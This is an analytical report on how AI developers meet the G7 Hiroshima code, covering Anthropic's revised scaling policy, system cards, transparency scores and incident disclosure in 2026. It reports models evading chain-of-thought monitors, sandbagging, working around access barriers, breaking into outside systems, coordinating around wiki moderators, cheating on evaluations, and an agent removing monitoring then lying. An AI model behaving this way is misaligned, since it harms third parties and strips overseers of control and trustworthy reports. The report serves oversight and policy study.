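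OpenAI therefore seems to have fallen short of its own promise but done more than Action 1 requires. A single round of outside red-teaming before release would arguably have satisfied the code. The new program also covers training, which is closer to what the G7 presumably meant by "several checkpoints".

### Anthropic's dropped promise

Under Action 5, developers should write, publish, implement and regularly update risk-management policies, and train staff in them. The best evidence that a developer has done this is its safety framework, a public document that sets out which dangerous abilities the developer looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one of the oldest of these frameworks. It is also a good test of how much Action 5 requires, because Anthropic removed the policy's best-known promise in February 2026.

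The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) came out in September 2023, a month before the code. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The second version, released in October 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

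Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

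Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could greatly accelerate research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until it is at least as safe as they are. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors have weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic rewrote the policy to prepare for. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this clarification doesn't commit it to pausing.

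Anthropic declared its support for the code in November 2023, so its new policy can be judged against it. The policy does well under Action 5. Anthropic published it with a list of changes and had updated it three more times by the end of May. One staff member is responsible for carrying it out, employees can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside reviewer will check whether the company followed its main procedures. Anthropic must now also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside review of these reports is compulsory only when a report covers models that could greatly accelerate research and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version.

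Action 5 sets no minimum content for these policies. A developer would probably comply if it published a one-page policy of judging each risk as it arose and revised that policy every year. Policies should be "regularly updated", but the updates don't have to strengthen them. Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without breaching Action 5, and none of the other actions requires a developer to stop. The old promise was closer to the Seoul commitments of 2024 than to anything in the code.

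Anthropic's actions under the new policy could still conflict with the code. If the risk from the whole industry is high, Anthropic can justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any decision that depends heavily on this argument. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. But the code's preamble rules out developing or deploying systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety", with no exception for risks that competitors also pose. If Anthropic reported such a risk and released the model anyway, critics could use its report to argue that it had broken the code, an accusation that would be harder to make against a company that published less.

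### How much risk is unreasonable?

Anthropic would probably answer such critics with Action 1, under which testing and mitigation should aim at systems that "do not pose unreasonable risks". It could argue that a risk is reasonable if stopping would leave the world no safer. The code doesn't define "unreasonable" or specify whether a developer should measure risk in absolute terms or against what is already on the market. If two companies got identical results in a test for biological weapons risk, one could release its model, the other could hold back, and both could claim to have followed Action 1. Courts use a similar word when they decide whether someone took reasonable care, but they have many past cases to guide them, while the code has no court or past cases.

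The usual reply is that nobody knows enough yet to write a precise standard, and that a loose one can adapt as the technology changes. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes a similar argument about companies' own commitments. He concedes that these are often vague and poorly justified, but rigorous risk management could take decades to develop, so he thinks companies should publish early attempts and keep improving them, as they do with their products. If he is right, critics would do better to check how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the questions it left open.

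Anthropic's experience with a self-replication threshold supports him. Its 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for any model that reached a certain level of ability to replicate autonomously. A year later, Anthropic, which would have had to pay for those safeguards, decided that this level didn't justify them and made it a trigger for further testing instead. If the G7 had written a similar limit into the code in October 2023, it might have been out of date within a year and would probably still be there. Applying a threshold also takes judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

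But the reply leaves out that people can see when a company breaks a precise rule. Anthropic's first policy required a round of tests every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic said it had improved the tests. Still, it could identify the delay as a lapse only because the policy set a specific interval, which a rule to avoid unreasonable risks does not.

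Karnofsky's argument is a good reason for the G7 to leave fixed thresholds out of the code, but it doesn't explain why developers shouldn't have to set their own. The G7 could ask each developer to state in advance which test results would make it hold back a model, and to publicly explain any later change to that list. Such a rule could adapt to changes in the technology just as well as the word "unreasonable" does. The G7 would also have examples to copy, since GovAI credits companies' safety frameworks with providing a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

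## Public reports on what a model can and cannot do

Under Action 3, developers should publish transparency reports for "all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". Most large developers already publish a suitable report, usually called a system card or model card, which describes a new model's abilities, limits and safety tests. These cards are some of the best public evidence of whether a developer follows the code.

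The G7 suggests that a report cover four things: the evaluations the developer ran for risks to safety, security, society and human rights; what the model can do, and any serious limits that affect where people should use it; its effects on society, such as discrimination or threats to privacy; and the results of red-teaming. The words "for example" come before this list, so a developer can leave an item out without clearly breaching the action. The report should also stay up to date and be clear enough for users, and for companies that build on the model, to interpret the model's output. The sentence on updates contains the phrase "as appropriate as", apparently left over from a longer qualification.

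### The GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity under its safety framework. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. These abilities give the public more reason than usual to want a good report on the model.

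The card is strongest on evaluations. In one test, OpenAI put a barrier in the model's way, such as an access-denied error, and recorded whether the model looked for a way around it. Astra did so in 19% of runs and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 64%. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff with both models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting stored data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

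OpenAI also published unfavorable results. The monitor caught Astra hunting for passwords and keys more often than it had caught Astra's predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and Astra's revealed less about its misbehavior. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI conceded that if later models continue this trend, it will probably soon be much less confident that it can detect misbehavior.

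Some of the figures on abilities and limits are useful to a business, such as a shop that wants Astra to order its supplies. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Astra made unauthorized transactions 4.3% of the time under the default policy of asking before important actions, compared with 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI deliberately made these tests tricky, so the rate in an ordinary shop is presumably lower, but the owner would be wise to set a spending limit.

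The evidence about effects on society is weaker. OpenAI tested how Astra responds to teenagers in six sensitive areas, including self-harm and eating disorders, and ran long conversations about mental health with simulated users. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all of these tests, but they don't measure how the replies affect the people who read them. OpenAI also warns that it chose difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often Astra gives a teenager a bad answer in normal use.

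The red-teaming results include some from Gray Swan, an outside company that builds tools for attacking AI systems. It tried to hijack Astra with prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Given 15 attempts per scenario, it succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

The AI Security Institute got more worrying results. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked open-source projects unrelated to the task, for instance by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, so the institute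 doesn't know how far the results apply to real systems.

OpenAI explained its decision to release Astra despite the monitoring problem largely by saying that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions. That supports choosing Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is a weaker reason to think Astra is safe enough, given that earlier OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI also added monitoring of all outside use in which Astra operates tools.

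OpenAI updated the card on three days in September, correcting health scores from misconfigured tests and adding a warning that a clean test result doesn't establish reliability elsewhere. The change log doesn't give the old health scores, so readers need a saved copy of the earlier card to see how large the error was. Anthropic keeps similar logs. It corrected a statement in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark. It had also trained on the public test set, though not on the semi-private puzzles used for its reported scores. Anthropic rewrote parts of another card after changing a safeguard that card described.

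The Astra card is tens of thousands of words long, so few users will read it all. It opens with a seven-point summary, which OpenAI also put on a separate page, *Safety overview* (2026). Most of the summary is readable, although not many users will know what a "Pareto improvement" is.

### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its most impressive test, the replay of 54,218 tasks. The tasks come from OpenAI's own staff, a simulator stood in for the tools, and OpenAI's monitor graded the results. OpenAI checked the simulator by having GPT-5.6 Sol guess which of two records was real. It picked Astra's replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. This is somewhat reassuring, though OpenAI ran this check itself too.

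Outside testers help only if they have enough time and access. Apollo Research had three days with Astra. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that, with so little time, the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. After an earlier Anthropic release, thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quoted the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford making much the same complaint about testers' time, though Wildeford credited Anthropic for disclosing it.

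Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, shows why cards are useful and where they need careful reading. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), reports that the model scored better than any other on Anthropic's main alignment test. The *System Card* (2026) also reports that when Opus 5.5 acted as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

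In the same card, Anthropic judges that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing the company's researchers and has not doubled the pace of development, and it states that external testing was consistent with this. METR (2026), one of the testers, had 10 business days of access and wasn't paid. It examined whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, but said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. "Consistent with" is therefore accurate, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for confirmation.

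Developers also have some control over what testers publish. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR still reported that the model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup, in one case by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. OpenAI evidently approved this embarrassing finding, but readers can't tell whether it asked METR to remove others.

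A system card's overall verdict is harder to check than its test results. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after disclosing security incidents. The change is informative, but outsiders have no scale for measuring how much more risk "low" means than "very low".

### Late and missing reports

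Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its card six weeks later, on 20 August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

None of the three clearly breached Action 3, which sets no date for the report and doesn't define a "significant" release. Google had labelled its model experimental, so it could argue that the real release came later. OpenAI could argue that GPT-4.1 wasn't significant. xAI had less of an excuse, since Grok 4 was its new flagship, but it eventually published a report. The report would have helped people most before then, when they were using the model without any account of how xAI had tested it.

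Critics complain more often about thin reports than missing ones. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi criticized Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro as brief and said it named tests without giving their results. In spring 2026, thezvi wrote in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's card for that model was thin compared with Anthropic's. These are one commentator's judgments, but readers can easily check whether results are missing, and a list of tests without results is hardly "meaningful information".

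A developer could define "significant" in advance. Anthropic had a similar rule for safety testing in 2025. A model needed a full new round of tests if it was notably more capable in risky areas, which the company tied to a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods), or if six months of improvements had accumulated. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but still ran some voluntary tests and published a card. OpenAI instead covered GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two smaller relatives of Astra, in an appendix to the Astra card.

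### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The Hugging Face attack, which began in a test, showed that such a model can still do harm. The heading of Action 3 covers all advanced AI systems, but the text calls for reports only on releases. A company could therefore use its most dangerous model internally for a year without publishing anything about it.

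Developers have begun to fill this gap without prompting from the code. According to the Astra card's section on internal use, OpenAI now requires alignment tests before staff can use such models and has people on call to stop a task that goes wrong. But the card came out with the public release, too late to inform anyone about the risks of the internal phase. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, isn't tied to a single release. It discusses unreleased models and the review a model goes through before staff can use it.

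### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and other researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have compiled since 2023. They score each company on 100 indicators of what it discloses about how it builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. In the first edition, which covered 10 companies, the highest scores were between 47 and 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. All eight developers that they scored again in 2024 improved, though OpenAI gained only one point.

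The trend reversed in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), where the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last place with 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reported that Meta dropped from 60 to 31.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced some indicators, made others stricter, and scored four of the 13 companies for the first time, including the two in last place. The fall in the average therefore doesn't measure how much less the same companies disclosed. A drop as large as Meta's is harder to attribute to these changes, although Meta was also scored on the new indicators.

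A low score also doesn't mean that a company has ignored Action 3. Companies were most secretive about training data and computing power, and neither is among the four things the code suggests reports include. OpenAI, for example, says little more about Astra's training data than that it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them to reduce personal information. That would earn few points on the index, but it doesn't conflict with Action 3. The index is more useful for explaining why companies differ. The Stanford researchers concluded that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, not on incentives across the industry. If they are right, by 2025 the code had not given companies much incentive to be open.

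### What SB 53 and the EU code of practice add

California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice both deal with some of the weak points in Action 3.

| | Action 3 | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the report is due | No date | By the day of release | By the time the model goes on the EU market, with a short extension in some cases |
| Who receives it | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks |
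| Required content | Four examples | Intended uses and restrictions; for the largest developers, also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role | Why the developer considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, with the supporting tests and safeguards |
| Updates | Keep it up to date | A new report for a substantially modified model | At least every six months for a signatory's most capable models |

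SB 53's main addition is a deadline. If it had been in force in 2025, Google and xAI would have had to publish their reports by the day of release, provided their models were above the law's computing threshold. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face fines of up to $1 million per violation. These large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the public doesn't see them.

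The EU code of practice requires developers of models with systemic risk to send full reports to the AI Office, which has the power to ask questions. Developers must also justify their decision that the risk is acceptable, which Action 3 does not require. The EU code adds much less to what the public can read.

The Hiroshima code still covers a wider range of risks than California's SB 53, which concentrates on catastrophes, defined by large numbers of deaths or very costly damage. A developer can therefore comply with SB 53 without mentioning discrimination or privacy, but should discuss both under Action 3 of the code.

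### Reasons for holding back

In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, the computing power used and how it had put together the training data. It cited competition and safety, the two standard reasons for secrecy. Competitors could copy a successful method, and criminals could learn from a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon. Companies may also worry that a list of training data would help copyright holders sue them.

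Safety is a sound reason to withhold methods but a much weaker reason to withhold results. The AI Security Institute reported how often Astra attacked outsiders and roughly what it did, without giving anyone a usable attack. Similarly, protecting trade secrets is a better reason to withhold training methods than the results of a bias test. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM has less to lose by disclosing because it isn't competing to build the most powerful model.

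If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can share it privately. SB 53 lets companies redact reports to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic voluntarily went further when METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It gave METR five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

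Such access doesn't guarantee a favorable review. Anthropic also shared non-public material for a review of its February 2026 risk report, in which it argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) published its assessment that this part of the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

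## Sharing information about incidents

Action 4 covers what a developer should tell others when it discovers a danger or when something goes wrong. Unlike the release of a system card, this often happens at a time the developer didn't choose. The incidents of 2026 were a hard test of this. By September, Google had become at least the fourth large developer that year to admit that its models had got into other organizations' real systems, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* (in Russian).

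### The text of Action 4

Under Action 4, developers should "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" with each other, governments, civil society and academia. This includes sharing evaluation reports, information on security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or not), and "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". For example, a developer that finds a new way to get past a chatbot's filters should warn other companies whose chatbots may have the same weakness.

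The OECD uses "AI actors" to mean the people and organizations that build, deploy or operate AI, not the systems themselves. The G7's clause on AI actors was presumably meant for people who try to get around a model's safeguards. In 2026, models did this themselves. A developer can still report such a case as an unintended capability or a safety risk.

The word "incident" appears only in the heading of Action 4, and the code never defines it. Like the rest of the code, the action has no deadline and no named recipient. Developers are asked to share information only "as appropriate", whether with public authorities or others, and their reports should "safeguard intellectual property rights". A company could cite those rights to withhold almost anything about an unreleased model.

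Action 2 encourages developers to keep incident records, which would be a useful starting point for sharing. But these records cover only the period after release, and the best-known incidents of 2026 happened during companies' own tests and training. A developer with no record of what its models did in training could still say it had followed Action 2.

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) reviewed the laws, voluntary codes and company policies under which developers share information about dangerous capabilities. It found that the requirements did not specify clearly enough what developers should share or when, and that none of the voluntary codes, including the G7's, required them to share anything before release. It proposed that developers inform a national AI safety institute as soon as their own tests show early signs of a dangerous capability. The G7 could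 hardly have written this into the code in October 2023, when Britain and the United States were only just setting up the first such institutes.

### Four incidents and their delays

The table shows the time from the start of each incident to the developer's first known disclosure. The times for Anthropic and Google are given as ranges because only the months are known. Either company may have privately told the affected organizations earlier.

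| Incident in 2026 | Start | First known disclosure by the developer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | About 20 July to Hugging Face, 21 July to the public | 9 to 10 days |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | 10 September, to the agency that runs Medicare | 83 days |
| Anthropic models enter three organizations' systems | April | 30 July, to the public | 91 to 120 days |
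| A Google Gemini model enters three companies' systems | May | September, to the public | At least 93 days |

These delays are fairly typical. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, has compiled a list of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents did harmful things their operators hadn't intended. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*

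Counting from the start of an incident is a little unfair to developers, who can't report what they haven't noticed. Counting from discovery would be better, but there is good evidence of the discovery date only for the two OpenAI cases.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was the first to publicly disclose the attack, three days after it ended. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes which systems the attackers reached, what the company had repaired and what it still didn't know, including whose model was responsible. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and reported the attack to law enforcement.

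In the post, Hugging Face also advised other companies to have an open-weight model ready for analyzing attacks. It had tried to analyze this one with commercial AI models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked its requests, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. The main reason to share information about incidents is to help others prepare, and a security team that read the post in July could prepare for this problem before it was under attack itself.

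Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems* reports that OpenAI realized its own agents were responsible only after reading about the attack, citing people familiar with the investigation whom Reuters interviewed. The two companies first communicated on or around 20 July. OpenAI said the reporting contained several inaccuracies but didn't identify them. Its own account, published on 21 July, says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally (OpenAI, 2026).

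Once OpenAI knew, it quickly published preliminary findings and added to them twice the following week. On 28 July it disclosed that the models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. It also reported a flaw in another company's software to the vendor, then waited a week before naming the software publicly. This order is sensible because announcing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, and it is probably what "responsible" should mean in Action 4.

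It was less clear whether OpenAI had informed the authorities. The National (2026) asked the FBI, the White House's cyber office and OpenAI two days after the announcement. The FBI declined to comment, and the other two had not replied by publication.

OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page review that OpenAI had requested. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had restricted the review to the events of 7 to 13 July. Drawing on the company's own report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before 7 July.

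One of those signs involved Hugging Face itself. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to its servers as early as 13 May. Researchers told Reuters that OpenAI's August report had covered only part of this (*OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, The Straits Times). The researchers had no evidence that the attempts in May led to a breach. But Hugging Face would have had almost two months' warning if OpenAI had noticed the attempts and told it.

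### The Medicare portal

The breach of the Medicare portal is easier to date because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from them. The agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June (18 June in California). OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

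OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Only the delay in reporting matters for Action 4, since the first delay was a failure of monitoring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the second delay to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but that he now thought it better to inform people "even with partial information". OpenAI had done that in July, when it published preliminary findings about Hugging Face. The difference may be that Hugging Face had already announced the attack, while nobody in Australia knew about theirs.

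OpenAI also chose a poor channel. It wrote to an address where members of the public can report security problems, and Services Australia's staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon blamed this on staff who saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The email was reasonably informative. In it, OpenAI described what the agent had read, reported no sign that it had reached patient records, and offered a briefing with evidence.

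Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach two weeks after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he complained about OpenAI's delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion. The released messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Victims, too, may have reasons to keep an incident quiet for a while.

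OpenAI has since reported a breach more quickly. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unauthorized contact with the internet, and that as a result it had alerted the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

### Did anyone fall short of Action 4?

OpenAI probably didn't breach the wording of Action 4, which a report after 83 days satisfies as well as a report after one. Services Australia is surely a "relevant public authority", and the code doesn't require a developer to find the right person there. OpenAI could have defended the wait as sharing information "responsibly", although Kwon didn't make that argument.

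Anthropic and Google are harder to judge. Anthropic announced its breaches on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI, and Anadolu Agency reported that they had happened during misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack. If that search also uncovered the April breaches, Anthropic disclosed them promptly once it knew. If Anthropic or Google knew in the spring, the delay looks much worse, but Action 4 does not distinguish between the two situations.

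OpenAI came closest to a breach in a case involving a German wiki. Agents linked to OpenAI had filled the dormant site with pages. When moderators began deleting these pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. Research by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found that the activity stopped abruptly after people or entities tied to OpenAI visited the wiki (reported in Fortune, 2026). The researchers took this as a sign that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down.

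According to Reuters reporting in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks but kept it secret while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after that reporting came out, and said the industry still had no clear standard for disclosing such behavior. If Reuters is right, OpenAI withheld information that other developers could have used to check their own systems for an unintended capability, agents coordinating through other people's websites. Action 4 explicitly lists such capabilities, but it also includes the words "as appropriate", and OpenAI could reply that the odd wiki pages hadn't seriously hurt anyone.

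### Where a developer could report

The main channel between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 whose members include all four developers that admitted breaches. One of its original aims, which Pistillo and Stix quote, was to set up "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing safety information among companies and with governments and others. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying advances in capability. This is probably the closest thing in practice to the mechanisms that Action 4 encourages developers to "establish or join".

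Confidentiality makes companies more willing to use such a channel, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing how much the companies share. A channel among frontier developers also doesn't reach the people whose systems an agent has entered. The agreement therefore can't replace direct warnings like the ones Hugging Face and Services Australia needed.

The OECD published a common format for incident reports in February 2025. It has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, covering matters such as what happened and what harm followed. A form would probably help, since only 24% of the incidents on Manifold's list had a full public explanation of the root cause, and only 12% had a disclosure of the exact model and version. But a developer that filled in the form would still have to decide where to send it.

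The OECD also runs a monitor of AI incidents, which uses news coverage rather than developers' reports. OECD's July entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), includes an AI-generated explanation that classifies the deletions as an incident because the harm had already occurred and the system had played a pivotal role in it. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly have led to harm but didn't. The Medicare breach is on the borderline between the two, since the agent read non-public files but apparently no patient records.

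On 16 October three American agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of what they call super intelligence. They define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. Because this definition depends on what the agent did, it covers incidents in which nobody was hurt. It would suit Action 4 well, because the point of sharing a near miss is to prevent the next one from doing damage.

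### Deadlines in California and Europe

SB 53 and the EU code of practice both set reporting deadlines that start when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it.

| | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | Critical safety incidents: mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophes, but also a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches, deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
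| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| First report | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Afterwards | No fixed schedule | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

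Neither the EU code nor SB 53 would have ensured that Australia found out about the Medicare breach sooner. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. If it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, a report was due by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI wrote to Australia, but that report would have gone to the EU. Under SB 53, OpenAI probably didn't have to report the breach, because nobody died or was injured and the risk of a catastrophe was remote.

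The wiki incident doesn't clearly fall under the EU code either. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI signed the code, but that an agent-filled wiki may be neither a security breach nor a serious harm.

OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, three weeks before the agent entered the Medicare portal, to explain how the company's practices match the Californian law and the EU code. The framework has a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. A company that designs its procedures around legal categories can easily be unprepared for an incident outside them.

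A newer case comes closer to the definition in California's SB 53. On 21 October OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed monitoring from a user's code during an internal task and then denied it. In a second case, an agent turned off security alerts. Deceiving people about a monitor resembles the last category in the definition, but the law also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which would be hard to show from one coding task. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) notes that no outside party was affected.

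Two US senators want shorter deadlines. Their bill, introduced in September, would give the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents that pose an acute risk to national security. It was still in committee in October.

### Why would a company report on itself?

The obvious objection to voluntary reporting is that it can harm the company that reports, while everyone else gets most of the benefit. After OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, it faced a government taskforce, a parliamentary hearing and a review of whether it had broken Australian law. According to Reuters, it was also preparing for a possible stock market listing in the summer of 2026, which made it a bad time to tell investors about rogue agents. A company in this position has good reason to delay reporting while it investigates further, or to decide that an incident is too small to mention.

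Voluntary reporting can also make a company that looks for incidents appear worse than one that doesn't. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more. A competitor that never searched its logs would have nothing to report, so its record would look better to a casual reader.

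The Medicare case is still good evidence that OpenAI shares information about incidents voluntarily. OpenAI was late, but it disclosed something embarrassing that it could probably have kept secret. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't written. OpenAI also disclosed the October incidents, which it could probably have kept secret because they happened entirely inside the company. On 16 September it also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior it had seen in the previous six months. Misalignment here means that a model acts in ways its developers didn't intend.

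Nearly all of these disclosures came after the Hugging Face attack. By then researchers and journalists were looking for traces of OpenAI's agents, and staying silent had become riskier. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them. The record therefore shows that companies will disclose a good deal under public pressure, but it shows much less about what they do without it. Nobody can count the incidents that companies have kept quiet, and Manifold's median of 70 days excludes them.

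A binding rule would remove part of the problem, because a company that reports no longer stands out when its competitors have to report too. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a developer can inform the state without informing the press. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting, and Kwon said a framework, which Australia's government was considering, would set "clear expectations".

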